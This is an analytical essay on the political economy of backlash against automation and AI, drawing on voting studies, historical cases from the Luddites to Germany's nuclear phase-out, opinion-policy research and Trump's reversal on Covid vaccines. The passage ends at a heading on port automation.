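| 95% lower | −3.75 | −0.26 | −0.01 | 260–278 |

Michigan, with its car factories, goes to Hillary Clinton with only slightly fewer robots. But she wins the presidency only in the last row, where she takes Pennsylvania by 0.01 points, about 600 votes out of more than six million. If the true effect were a tenth smaller than the estimate, Trump would have kept Pennsylvania even with no new robots. The standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, is nearly 30% of the estimate. So Trump probably won Michigan because of robots, but the chance that he won the presidency because of them is not much better than even.

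The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed. A Michigan parts maker without robots might have lost its orders to a foreign competitor, and its workers might have voted for Trump anyway.

Trump barely mentioned technology in the 2016 campaign. Frey and colleagues point out that a promise to bring back factory jobs implies a promise to restrict automation, since machines had taken many of them, but they doubt that many voters made that connection. Trump was also the challenger. Research on the presidential elections from 2008 to 2016, summarized in *Political Uncertainty and the Timing of Mass Layoffs*, found that white voters in areas with heavy manufacturing layoffs tended to support Republican challengers. A Democrat was president at the 2012 and 2016 elections, so these votes could have been for the Republicans or simply against the party in power.

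### Why workers blame something else

In the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Yet workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want tighter limits on immigration. This was true even of people in jobs that imports can't replace, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. Their opposition to free trade suggests misplaced blame. Their opposition to immigration is weaker evidence of it, because immigrants do compete for some restaurant jobs.

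Voters may blame foreigners rather than machines for several reasons. A factory that closes and moves to Mexico is easier to notice than one that automates and hires fewer people. Politicians can also easily blame foreign workers and immigrants, and offer a tariff or a wall as a remedy. Few people want to give up cash machines or personal computers to save the jobs they replaced. Gallego and Kurer (2022) reviewed research on technology and politics and also thought that voters may blame the wrong things for economic harm because they don't fully understand its causes.

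Information alone doesn't seem to correct the mistake. *No Rage Against Machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) describes three experiments by Baobao Zhang in which telling people about workplace automation neither reduced their opposition to globalization nor increased their support for policies to prepare workers. Automation may even provoke hostility to immigrants directly. Anelli and colleagues cite an experiment in which people chose to lay off more immigrant workers when new labor-saving machinery caused the layoffs than when a general restructuring did.

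Some workers blame machines when asked about them. In a 2014 survey cited by Frey and colleagues, 35% of Americans aged 25 to 54 who were out of work but able to work said technology replacing jobs was one reason they had no job, and 32% named jobs going overseas. But these respondents chose from a list, and hardly anyone in the 2016 election survey volunteered technology as an answer.

Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc (2025), in *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes*, tested whether the cause of a layoff changes the kind of leader people want. They gave 3,500 Americans an account of 1,000 layoffs caused by offshoring, automation or an ordinary bankruptcy, then asked whether politicians should try to prevent the layoffs and what sort of leader would do it best. Compared with bankruptcy, both offshoring and automation made people more likely to want politicians to act.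 Only offshoring increased demand for authoritarian leaders, meaning those willing to "use force" or ignore the rules, according to McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026).

In an earlier draft, *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc proposed that offshoring and automation affect politics differently because offshoring benefits an identifiable group of outsiders, foreign workers, and automation does not. If they are right, anger about lost jobs depends heavily on who seems to have gained from the loss.

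In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) showed people in ten countries excerpts from candidates' speeches that promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. Some speeches also attacked elites, and others combined those attacks with ethnic nationalism. Promises to protect workers from technology drew less support than the other promises, but workers who felt vulnerable to technology liked all three kinds of speech.

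The evidence that workers blame foreigners also comes from a period when politicians rarely gave them anything else to blame. Clinton was the only major presidential candidate in 2016 to acknowledge the problem of automation, and her campaign website mentioned it just six times. Workers might have blamed machines more often if a prominent candidate had told them to, but nobody has tested this in a national election.

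### Punishment for the incumbent, or a reward for blaming others

Voters usually punish a governing party for a bad economy, and the cause may affect how severely. In a 2011 study of American presidential elections, the political scientist Yotam Margalit used eight years of records of jobs lost to foreign competition at individual plants. The president's party lost more votes where local jobs disappeared because of foreign competition, especially offshoring, than where they disappeared for other reasons, even though the president could blame foreigners for those losses.

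Compensation protected the president to some extent. Between 2000 and 2004, he lost fewer votes in areas where the government had approved more of the affected workers for special training and income support. Gingrich found that differences between countries in early retirement benefits, public services and labor market rules had little effect on how workers exposed to technology voted. Where they did have an effect, exposed workers voted more for both the left and right-wing populists. The results may differ because the American program compensated particular workers for a particular loss, whereas national welfare spending reaches everyone and is not obviously a response to automation. The American program was for workers hurt by trade, so Margalit's result may not apply to those who lose their jobs to software.

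By contrast, Trump won votes as a populist in government by visibly siding with threatened workers. A 2024 working paper by the economists David Autor, Anne Beck, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that the tariffs he imposed in 2018 and 2019 did not raise employment in the industries they protected, and that foreign retaliation reduced employment, mainly in farming. Even so, people in areas whose industries the tariffs protected became less likely to identify as Democrats and more likely to vote for Trump in 2020, though not by enough for him to win the election.

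These studies support two opposed predictions for a populist who governs during a wave of automation.

The first possibility is that voters will punish the leader as the incumbent. This follows from Margalit's results and from the lower satisfaction with government among Europeans exposed to automation, and it agrees with the estimates behind Hall's two-point threshold. A challenger who promised in 2016 to bring back jobs would, once in office, have to answer for jobs that had not returned.

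The second is that voters will reward the leader for blaming someone else. This follows from the tariff study and from the hostility of threatened workers to trade and immigration. *How voters respond to economic shocks from abroad* (Ciobanu and van Spanje, 2025) makes the related argument that economic damage from abroad may increase support for the government.

The presidents' different positions on trade could reconcile the two results. The voters in Margalit's study saw jobs go abroad under presidents who broadly supported free trade, while voters in 2020 were judging a president who had attacked it. Voters may therefore punish a leader who defends the supposed cause of the damage but spare one who seems to fight it. On this reading, a populist who promotes AI needs voters to blame something else for the damage.

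That is a bigger risk for Trump than for most leaders, because many of the voters who already see technology as a threat to jobs are Republicans. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* reports that Americans who think technology mostly replaces workers were more likely to have voted Republican, while those who think it mostly helps workers were more likely to have voted Democratic. The belief isn't inherently right-wing, since Canadians who expected technology to replace workers leaned toward the left-wing New Democratic Party. People who held this belief favored policies to limit job losses, including immigration restrictions, which have little to do with technology. The evidence from 2020 suggests that offering them such restrictions could win votes even if it saved no jobs.

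Large economic shocks may also change fewer votes than people expect. Margalit's later review, *Political Responses to Economic Shocks*, concluded that losing a job or a large part of one's income has a clear but often temporary effect on political attitudes and a more limited effect on votes. Such shocks increase support for redistribution, which helps the left, but they also reduce trust in institutions, which can help populists or keep people from voting.

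### How AI differs from robots

Robots mostly replaced people without degrees. Frey and colleagues described the main victims as low-skilled men and the winners as college-educated women. The scores that Anelli and colleagues used rate an occupation as safe if it requires creativity, social skill or dexterity in awkward spaces. A junior copywriter would have looked well protected on that measure, but AI systems now write advertising copy. Estimates of how robots changed votes can't simply be applied to AI, because the people at risk are different.

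Displaced graduates are also less likely to turn to the radical right. Among Europeans with the same exposure to robots and similar values, production workers were about 7.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people in social and cultural professions, such as teaching. If Kirk was right that the first Americans to lose their jobs to AI will mostly be Democrats, their anger might only add to majorities the party already has in large cities. Those job losses would then be less dangerous to a Republican president than the loss of the same number of factory jobs in Michigan.

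But the last wave of technology also benefited some workers and the parties they voted for. Anelli and colleagues cite British research finding that educated workers in industries that used computers heavily became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. If AI reduces the pay or prospects of such workers, parties that gained their votes as computers made them richer could lose those votes.

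AI also has identifiable beneficiaries. The heads of the AI companies give interviews, and some appear with the president, whereas few people could name anyone who got rich from welding robots. If Baccini and colleagues are right that offshoring provokes anger because voters can see who gains, AI could provoke more anger than earlier automation did. But it may not, because most Americans still don't recognize the names of Altman or Amodei, and because most of the prominent AI executives are Americans, whereas the gain from offshoring went to foreigners. Baccini's team planned to study reactions to job losses from AI next.

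A challenger, or a rival within the president's own party, can attack these executives more easily than the president can. In 2016 Trump could blame foreign workers and the politicians who had let jobs leave, because he had not held office. A president who has praised the AI companies and hosted their leaders would find it harder to present them as the elite that betrayed ordinary workers. The experiment by Borwein and colleagues suggests that vulnerable workers would listen to an opponent who made that case.

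The party in power would have trouble using compensation to limit the electoral damage. Officials can list the people who worked at a closed plant, but they can't identify the people a company would have hired for junior jobs it left unfilled. A government could pay all young people looking for work, but that would be a general benefit, the kind that had little effect on votes in Gingrich's study.

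## When have governments given way to opposition to a technology?

In 1812 and again in 1830, the British government used soldiers and death sentences against workers who broke the machines that were replacing them. In March 2011, the German government ordered the country's seven oldest nuclear reactors to shut down in response to a nuclear accident in Japan. Four factors help explain the difference: who was hurt, whether they could vote, how concentrated the harm was, and what the government stood to lose by yielding. Larger studies of how policy follows public opinion can help test explanations drawn from a handful of cases.

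### Britain against the machine breakers

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire they attacked stocking frames, which some employers were using to make cheap goods at reduced rates of pay. In Yorkshire they attacked machines that finished woollen cloth. Parliament passed the Frame Breaking Act of 1812, which made frame-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York.

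The workers had also tried legal means. Nottingham's framework knitters promoted a bill to regulate their trade, which the House of Commons passed but the House of Lords rejected in 1812. Woollen workers had relied on a 1551 law that banned gig mills, machines that raise the nap of cloth, but Parliament repealed it in 1809 despite their opposition.

In June 1812 ministers did yield to a different campaign and withdrew the Orders in Council, wartime trade restrictions that had cost British manufacturers much of their American market. The merchants and manufacturers who had petitioned against the restrictions had allies in Parliament. Few of the Luddites could vote, and large textile towns such as Manchester and Leeds had no members of Parliament of their own.

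The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, who co-wrote the study of robots and Trump's 2016 vote, argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that for most of history rulers gained little from machines that replaced workers and had good reason to fear the unrest they caused, so they often sided with the workers. According to a well-known account, Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent for the stocking frame, the machine the Luddites later broke, because it would take work from hand knitters. By the late 18th century, Britain's rulers depended on trade and manufacturing, and falling behind competing states such as France had become more dangerous to them than riots at home.

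Frey's argument explains why British policy changed even though the workers' complaint stayed much the same. But it is hard to test because rulers' interests are easiest to identify after they have chosen a side.

The Swing riots of 1830 were named after Captain Swing, an invented leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. They began in Kent and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters often attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Laborers had done this work by hand and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold.

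Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They located machines through farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1% of those with at least one.

That comparison could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrumental variable. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers sowed more often on light soils than on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Soil type was not clearly related to unrest before 1830, so it probably affected the riots through the machines.

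With this method, one extra machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more incidents from 1830 to 1832, compared with about 0.4 in the simpler analysis. The researchers attribute much of the difference to incomplete records, since newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines. The average parish had 0.3 incidents, so the larger estimate is better evidence that machines caused riots than of how many riots each machine caused.

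The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where displaced laborers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, the shared land where many laborers had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both patterns as suggestive because their soil-based method was too weak to use on parts of the sample.

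Some Norfolk magistrates advised farmers to stop using threshing machines, but the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, told magistrates across the country not to make such concessions. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out 19. Farm laborers could not vote, and the landowners who could vote profited from the machines.

The laborers may have had more success with farmers than with ministers. A 2017 draft of the same study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had rioted. This claim deserves less confidence than the finding about the causes of the riots because the published version doesn't repeat it.

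Caprettini and Voth also note research linking the riots to a period of institutional reform. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote, but not to laborers. Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more important it is for welfare systems to protect those who lose out. Parliament did the opposite in 1834, when it made poor relief harder to get.

### Adjustment in the United States

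Most American factory workers could vote in 1933, when about a quarter of the labor force was unemployed. That April the Senate passed a bill to limit the working week to 30 hours, which would have spread the remaining work among more people. President Franklin Roosevelt backed a different measure, the National Industrial Recovery Act, under which each industry wrote a code on wages, hours and competition. The first code, for cotton textiles, limited workers to 40 hours a week and mills to running their machines for two 40-hour shifts a week. Some later codes restricted the installation of new machinery.

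Although the government adopted these rules during mass unemployment, they are weak evidence that public anger can force a government to act against a technology, because the mill owners wanted them. Their trade association had spent years trying to reduce overproduction, which was driving down prices, and a legal limit on machine hours bound every competitor at once. The mills also had more machines than orders, so the limits were a small concession for both the industry and the government. The Supreme Court ended the codes in May 1935.

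Fear of machines returned in the early 1960s, when people used the word "automation" much as they now use "AI". Unemployment rose from 4.8% in February 1960 to 7.1% in May 1961. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy said the major domestic challenge of the decade was to maintain full employment while machines replaced workers, and Congress passed a law to fund retraining. In 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM.

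The commission reported in February 1966 that technology influenced which workers lost their jobs, but that the number who did depended far more on overall demand for goods and services. It recommended a minimum income for families and public jobs for people who couldn't find work. Congress did not enact the minimum income. Unemployment had by then fallen below 4%, which removed most of the pressure to act.

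This episode helps test Hall's prediction that a two-point rise in unemployment will set off a severe backlash if people blame AI for it. Unemployment rose by 2.3 points between February 1960 and May 1961, and the next year a president endorsed the claim that machines threatened jobs. The government responded with retraining and a study, and banned nothing. One case can't refute the prediction, especially since a recession caused much of the rise and growth soon reversed it. But it suggests that governments can get through such a period with compensation alone if jobs return quickly.

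The American workers were better placed than the Luddites because they had votes and unions. But the harm fell on particular industries and towns, and a retraining program could target them. Slowing automation across the economy would have meant giving up productivity growth, which was raising wages elsewhere.

### Germany's reversal on nuclear power

In autumn 2010, German Chancellor Angela Merkel extended the operating lives of the country's nuclear reactors by an average of 12 years, undoing much of a phase-out that a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had made law in 2002. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and on March 15 the government ordered the seven oldest reactors offline. An eighth, already out of service, stayed shut.

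Baden-Württemberg, a southwestern state that Merkel's Christian Democrats had governed since 1953, was due to vote on March 27. It had four operating reactors, and its government had recently bought a large stake in the company that ran them. According to minutes of a meeting with industry leaders, the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, linked the suspension to the coming state elections. The industry federation said the minutes were wrong. Merkel said an accident in a country as technically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk.

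The Christian Democrats lost power in the state despite the concession. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24%, and one of them became premier. Nobody can know whether the Christian Democrats would have done even worse without the suspension, but a sudden change so close to an election may have looked insincere. Merkel then made the policy permanent. In June the federal parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023.

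This was a full reversal, since in less than a year the same leader went from extending the life of nuclear power to deciding to end it. It happened without physical harm to any German. The fear reached well beyond the towns near reactors, and the people who felt it could vote for an established party whose founding cause was opposition to nuclear power.

Merkel also had less to lose by giving way than some other leaders would have had. Nuclear plants produced a little over a fifth of Germany's electricity, the main opposition parties already favored closing them, and the 2002 law provided a model. Four power companies bore the largest direct losses, and the government agreed in 2021 to pay them about €2.4 billion. In France, reactors produced about three quarters of the electricity, and the government kept them running after the same accident. The comparison suggests that governments give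 way more readily when they have less to lose, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the two countries also differ in many other ways, including the strength of their anti-nuclear movements.

Advocates of technology see the stagnation of nuclear power as a warning. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) argues that public anxiety after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, reinforced by reactive political decisions, contributed to decades of stagnation in nuclear energy. The institute, which wants governments to embrace AI, does not estimate how much of the stagnation came from politics, and rising construction costs also held nuclear power back. It also points out that AI has not yet had a comparable accident, which matters for predictions about AI.

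### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

The European Union approved several genetically modified crops in the 1990s, then stopped approving new ones in October 1998 without formally banning them. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, said they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and on tracing ingredients through the food supply. The other governments could not gather enough votes to overrule them. Approvals resumed in May 2004, a month after the new rules took effect.

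Scientists had not shown that eating the approved genetically modified crops harmed anyone, but consumers distrusted them. This was partly because the British government had admitted in 1996 that a fatal human brain disease was probably linked to eating beef from infected cattle, after years of assurances that the meat was safe. Supermarkets began removing genetically modified ingredients from their own-brand products. Green parties were in the French, German and Italian governments, so some ministers opposed the crops too.

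European governments lost little by halting approvals of genetically modified crops. Their farmers grew hardly any of these crops, and shoppers could buy conventional food at much the same price. American maize growers lost most of their European market, but they could not vote in Europe. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. By then approvals had resumed.

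The halt shows how a government can restrict a technology without announcing a change of position. New crops needed approval before sale, so ministers only had to withhold it. Import approvals resumed once the labeling rules were in place, but farmers in most of Europe still grow no modified crops, and since 2015 EU law has let individual countries ban growing them.

### How often policy follows public opinion

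Historians remember governments that changed course but tend to forget the many complaints that led nowhere. Political scientists have tried to avoid this bias by comparing policy with public opinion across hundreds of issues.

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, examined American surveys and policies from 1935 to 1979. When opinion changed, policy often moved in the same direction, especially if the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They also found evidence that opinion affected policy more than the reverse, but they warned against concluding that American government is generally responsive to the public.

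Gilens (2012), in *Affluence and influence*, illustrates the method with space exploration. If support for spending on it falls over some period, the researcher checks whether actual spending falls too. The method is good at detecting whether policy moves with opinion, but it can't show whether people got the policy they wanted. Suppose support for a data center moratorium rose from 50% to 70% and the government responded by requiring data centers to publish their water use. The method would count this concession as a match, just as it would count a moratorium, because opinion and policy moved in the same direction.

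Studies that use stricter measures find less agreement between policy and public opinion. According to Gilens, Alan Monroe examined whether the government made the changes that the public said it wanted. He found only modest agreement for the 1960s and 1970s and less for the 1980s and 1990s, though agreement was better on issues that people considered important. *Responding to whom?* summarizes similar research and reports that policy agrees with majority opinion only about half the time in American states and 63% of the time in a comparable European study. Some of this agreement must be coincidental, since a government may adopt a popular policy for its own reasons.

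At the other extreme, Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and James Stimson found that the public's general mood about the size of government translated almost fully into policy. Their result concerns the overall direction of government, so a president could follow the public mood on taxes and health care and still ignore it on a single issue such as AI.

Many studies compare opinion in each district with the votes of its representative. They usually find a strong correlation, but can't easily distinguish politicians who give way to voters from those who always agreed with them. Only the first kind of case is evidence of how a leader committed to AI would behave.

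The condition that opinion must change by a lot is hard to meet. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, reported on 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans more than once. On 58% of them, opinion changed by less than six percentage points, the smallest change they could reliably distinguish from sampling error. Of 556 significant changes, only 13% were 20 points or more, and those usually took many years.

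Recent shifts in opinion on AI are ordinary by this standard. Answers to Pew's question about job losses and Gallup's about harm have moved by only seven or eight points in a year or two. These questions are about beliefs rather than policies, so the comparison is rough. But if the pattern holds, slow growth in worry alone probably won't produce the kind of opinion change that policy most reliably follows.

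Large events can shift public opinion. Page and Shapiro traced nearly all the significant changes they found in public opinion to social trends, major events or new information, including news reports of what experts, commentators and popular presidents said. Fukushima was one such event. A sudden wave of layoffs that employers openly attributed to AI might be another, although a president who remained popular could also use the news coverage to defend the technology.

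### The public as a thermostat

A leader who makes a concession may reduce the demand for stronger measures. In the model from *The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien 1995), the public demands more of a policy when the government provides less than people want, and the demand weakens as policy catches up, much as a thermostat stops calling for heat once a room is warm enough.

In symbols, R = W − P, where W is the level of policy the public wants, P is the level the government provides, and R is the demand for more. Changes over time follow the same rule:

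ΔR = ΔW − ΔP

Suppose the strictness of AI regulation runs from 0 to 100, the public wants 60 and the government provides 20. The demand for more regulation is the gap between them, 40. If the government raises regulation to 35, demand falls to 25, although people still want 60. If a wave of layoffs then raises what they want to 80, demand rises to 45, which is higher than before the concession.

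The model also implies that a leader who removes regulation will increase demand for it, even if nobody's underlying views change. In the example, cutting regulation from 20 to 10 would raise demand from 40 to 50.

Wlezien tested the model on federal budgets from 1977 to 1991. In annual surveys, Americans said whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on defense and on five areas of social policy. Wlezien subtracted the percentage answering "too much" from the percentage answering "too little" to get net support for more spending. Since no survey measured the level of defense spending people wanted, he used their dislike of the Soviet Union as a substitute.

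Other things being equal, when Congress increased the defense budget by 1% after inflation, net support for further increases fell by 2.7 points. Net support also tended to rise by about 11.5 points a year when neither the budget nor feelings about the Soviet Union changed. By these estimates, the budget had to grow by about 4.3% a year after inflation (11.5 divided by 2.7) to keep net support from rising. A single concession to opponents of a technology could likewise satisfy people for a while and then lose its effect.

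The public reacted much less to social spending. A 1% increase in the total social budget reduced net support by 0.18 points, and people mostly did not react to the budgets of particular programs, apart from welfare. Wlezien's explanation is that there is little news about specific social programs. Similarly, people might notice and respond to a ban on data centers, but few would notice a new benchmark for testing AI models.

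The study covers 15 years of budgets, which measure policy in dollars, and AI regulation has no comparable unit. More importantly, it tests how the public responds to the government, not whether the government responds to the public. It can explain why a concession might be enough for a leader under pressure, but not predict whether the leader will make one.

### Legislators whose districts lost jobs

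The closest evidence on how politicians respond to job losses comes from research on imports. Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, studied votes in the House of Representatives from 1990 to 2010. Hall is the political economist who later proposed the two-point threshold. They used the fact that Chinese imports hit some districts much harder than others, depending on what local factories made.

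Representatives of the districts that suffered more cast more protectionist votes on trade bills, but their votes on other bills did not change. The effect was strongest where the incumbent was most at risk of losing the seat, which suggests that fear of defeat caused at least part of it.

Those representatives were no more likely to lose re-election or face a challenge from within their party. Feigenbaum and Hall think incumbents more likely protected themselves by changing their votes on trade than that voters didn't care. The threatened incumbents changed their votes most. If so, a lack of losses at the polls is poor evidence that an issue is harmless to politicians, since they may have changed position in time to avoid them. For the same reason, the evidence on robots and voting can't show how many votes leaders would have lost if they had not adapted.

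Exposed districts did, however, become more likely over time to elect Republicans to Congress, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents entirely escaped electoral punishment. The disagreement affects the claim about re-election more than the claim about votes on trade bills.

Representatives also had an easy way to respond to import competition. Congress was already voting on trade, and voters understood the connection between a trade bill and a closed factory. A representative could oppose a bill without having to stop it, because one vote in 435 rarely decides the outcome. Presidents have fewer ways to distance themselves from a national policy, as Margalit's findings on trade losses and presidential votes suggest. If the pattern carries over to AI, members of Congress in marginal seats would break with a pro-AI president on the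 bills their voters notice long before the president changed course.

### The conditions that recur in reversals

The table compares the six historical cases. It counts both actual harm and fear of harm as reasons for opposition, because fear was enough in Germany and the EU.

| Case | People hurt or afraid | Could they vote? | Concentration of harm | Cost of yielding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
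| Luddites, 1811–1816 | Textile workers | Mostly not | A few textile districts | Industrial advantage in wartime | Repression |
| Swing riots, 1830 | Farm laborers | No | Wheat-growing areas | Landowners' profits | Repression |
| US industry codes, 1933–1935 | Unemployed and factory workers | Mostly | Nationwide | Small, as factories were idle | Limits on machine hours |
| US automation commission, 1964–1966 | Workers in automating industries | Mostly | Particular industries and towns | Slower productivity growth | Study and retraining |
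| German nuclear power, 2011 | The general public | Yes | Spread nationwide | A fifth of electricity, plus compensation | Reversal |
| EU crop approvals, 1998–2004 | Consumers | Yes | Spread across many countries | Small for Europe | Six-year halt |

Opponents of the technology could vote in every case except the British ones, but that doesn't explain why some governments helped people adjust to a technology while others abandoned it. American workers in the 1960s could vote and got retraining, whereas German voters got an industry shut down.

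When a technology harms a particular group, governments seem to help that group, or repress it if it is weak, because they can do either without restricting the technology. When almost everyone feels at risk, there is no particular group to compensate. A payment would not have reassured a German parent worried about radiation. Job losses from AI are likely to be concentrated, like those from automation in the 1960s, unless they spread so widely that most households fear for their income.

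The explanation with the best support across the cases is that governments give way when they lose little by doing so. Both reversals happened where people had a tolerable substitute and where most of the direct losses fell on a few companies or on foreigners. The 1930s limits on machines also came when machines were standing idle. France is an especially good example because it blocked new genetically modified crops, which it could easily do without, but kept the reactors that supplied most of its electricity. Earlier rulers who blocked machines to protect workers also fit, if Frey is right that those rulers had little to gain from the machines.

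In both reversals, voters also agreed on the cause of their fear, and parties that had opposed the technology for years were already in government or ready to take their votes. The decision was simple to carry out because ministers could order a reactor to close or refuse to approve a seed.

Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since several of the conditions occurred together. A different selection might give more weight to industry lobbying or to the leader's personality. Neither reversal involved a populist leader, and neither arose from lost jobs. Data centers are the closest match in AI, because officials have to approve them and a town that refuses one can still use AI. A national government has much more to lose, because a country that refuses them all would have to rely on computing power built elsewhere.

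## When a populist leader and his supporters disagree, who gives way?

A populist who promotes an unpopular technology can be accused of breaking his promise to speak for ordinary people against an elite. Angela Merkel never made that promise, so her voters could not accuse her of breaking it. But a populist also tends to have more devoted supporters, and some of them may come to like the technology because he does. Political scientists have good evidence that supporters often adopt their leader's opinions, though in some well-known cases a populist leader has backed down.

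### How supporters come to agree with a leader

A poll might find that people who dislike AI mostly vote for candidates who criticize it. Their opinion of AI may have decided their vote, or they may have chosen a candidate first and then adopted the candidate's opinion. A single poll can't distinguish the two.

Lenz (2012), in *Follow the leader?*, used panel surveys, in which researchers interview the same people several times. He compared what people thought before an issue suddenly became prominent with what they thought and how they voted afterward. If opinions drive votes, people who learn they disagree with their candidate should switch candidates, but if people follow leaders, they should keep the candidate and change their opinion.

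In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security (public pension) taxes, and Al Gore attacked the idea. Voters who learned the candidates' positions during the campaign tended to adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred. Lenz also studied the Dutch election of May 1986, held less than four weeks after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, but found little sign that nuclear power had begun to weigh more heavily in people's votes.

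But Lenz also found that voters judge politicians on performance, such as the state of the economy. In his account, a leader has a lot of freedom to take unpopular positions but is much more likely to lose support over bad results.

Lenz had to wait for events to make an issue prominent. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could run an experiment without inventing any positions for Trump, because he had taken both sides on many issues, such as raising the minimum wage. They told some people that Trump supported the liberal position on an issue, told others that he supported the conservative one, and asked a third group for its opinion without mentioning him.

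Many Republicans moved in whichever direction Trump had supposedly taken, even when it was liberal. The liberal statements should have had little effect if conservative principles shaped Republicans' opinions, yet people who called themselves conservatives were among the most likely to follow him, along with strong Republicans, people who approved of him and people who knew little about politics. In a follow-up study, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Democrats also moved toward positions linked to Barack Obama, though the effect was clearer for Trump.

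Experiments with real politicians have produced similar results. In a 2017 study by David Broockman and Daniel Butler, American state legislators sent letters to constituents, and the researchers randomly chose which letters stated the legislator's position on an issue. Constituents often adopted the position, even when the letter gave almost no reasons for it. Those who had previously disagreed did not think worse of the legislator.

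This research is limited because people know most of the issues it covered, such as tax rates or foreign treaties, mainly from politics and the news, and because changing a survey answer has no consequences for the respondent. People may be less willing to follow a leader on a matter that affects them directly.

Republican opinion on trade suggests how far a leader might move his supporters. The party had supported free trade for decades, but in Pew's surveys, the share of Republican voters who thought free trade agreements had been good for the country fell from about half in May 2015, just before Trump entered the presidential race, to about a third in August 2016. Some of that change may have come from voters who already disliked trade joining the party because of him.

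### How supporters can make a leader move

Supporters who disagree with a leader can withdraw their support without voting for the other party. They can stay home on election day, back a rival in a primary, or stop donating and attending rallies. A populist is especially vulnerable to losing visible enthusiasm, because he relies on cheering crowds as evidence that he speaks for the people.

The order of events helps tell the two accounts apart. If a leader states a position and keeps it, and his supporters' opinions then move toward his, they are taking cues from him. If their opinions stay the same and he changes his position, they have constrained him. It is also possible that neither changes because the supporters don't care enough about the disagreement to act on it.

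In each of the four episodes below, a populist leader sided with people who objected to something, though in one case he had not previously disagreed with them. The episodes therefore can't show how often leaders give way. They are more useful for showing who had to object and what a leader was prepared to give up.

### Trump and the Covid vaccines

In May 2020 Trump's government launched Operation Warp Speed, which paid drug companies to develop and manufacture Covid vaccines quickly. American regulators authorized the first vaccine that December. After leaving office, Trump recommended vaccination at a conservative conference in February 2021 and on Fox News in March.

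On August 21, 2021, Donald Trump recommended the COVID-19 vaccines at a rally in Cullman, Alabama, and part of the crowd booed. He answered that they had their "freedoms". That December, an audience in Dallas booed when he said he had received a booster dose.

Trump retreated gradually. In January 2022 he called politicians who would not say whether they had had a booster "gutless". By July he was telling a rally in Alaska that he was proud of a word he was not allowed to mention, meaning "vaccine". During his next campaign he promised to cut federal funding for schools that required vaccination, and in February 2025 he signed an order doing so for schools that required Covid vaccines. In August 2025 his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, canceled nearly $500 million of projects using mRNA, the technology behind two of the main Covid vaccines.

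The people who booed were core supporters, since they had come to see him speak, but they did not represent all of his voters. In a September 2021 survey by KFF, a health research organization, roughly six in ten Republican adults said they had received at least one vaccine dose.

Trump's recommendation also seems to have persuaded some people even as the crowds booed it. In October 2021 the economist Bradley Larsen and colleagues spent about $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed clips of Trump recommending the vaccine, and ran them in 1,014 randomly chosen counties. They estimated that the advertisements led to about 104,000 more vaccinations. The statistical evidence for that figure is fairly weak, but in another experiment, reading endorsements by Republican politicians also increased unvaccinated Republicans' intention to get vaccinated.

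Both accounts are therefore partly right about this episode. Some quiet supporters followed Trump's cue, but the loudest ones made him stop giving it. Rivals for the 2024 nomination, such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, were courting the same skeptics, which gave the booing more weight.

When Trump gave way to his supporters on vaccines, he lost the credit for what was arguably the greatest success of his first term. He did not lose an ally or a policy, since he was out of office when he fell silent about the vaccines and had never favored compulsory vaccination. Most people who wanted a vaccine had already received one.

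### Trump and the automation of ports

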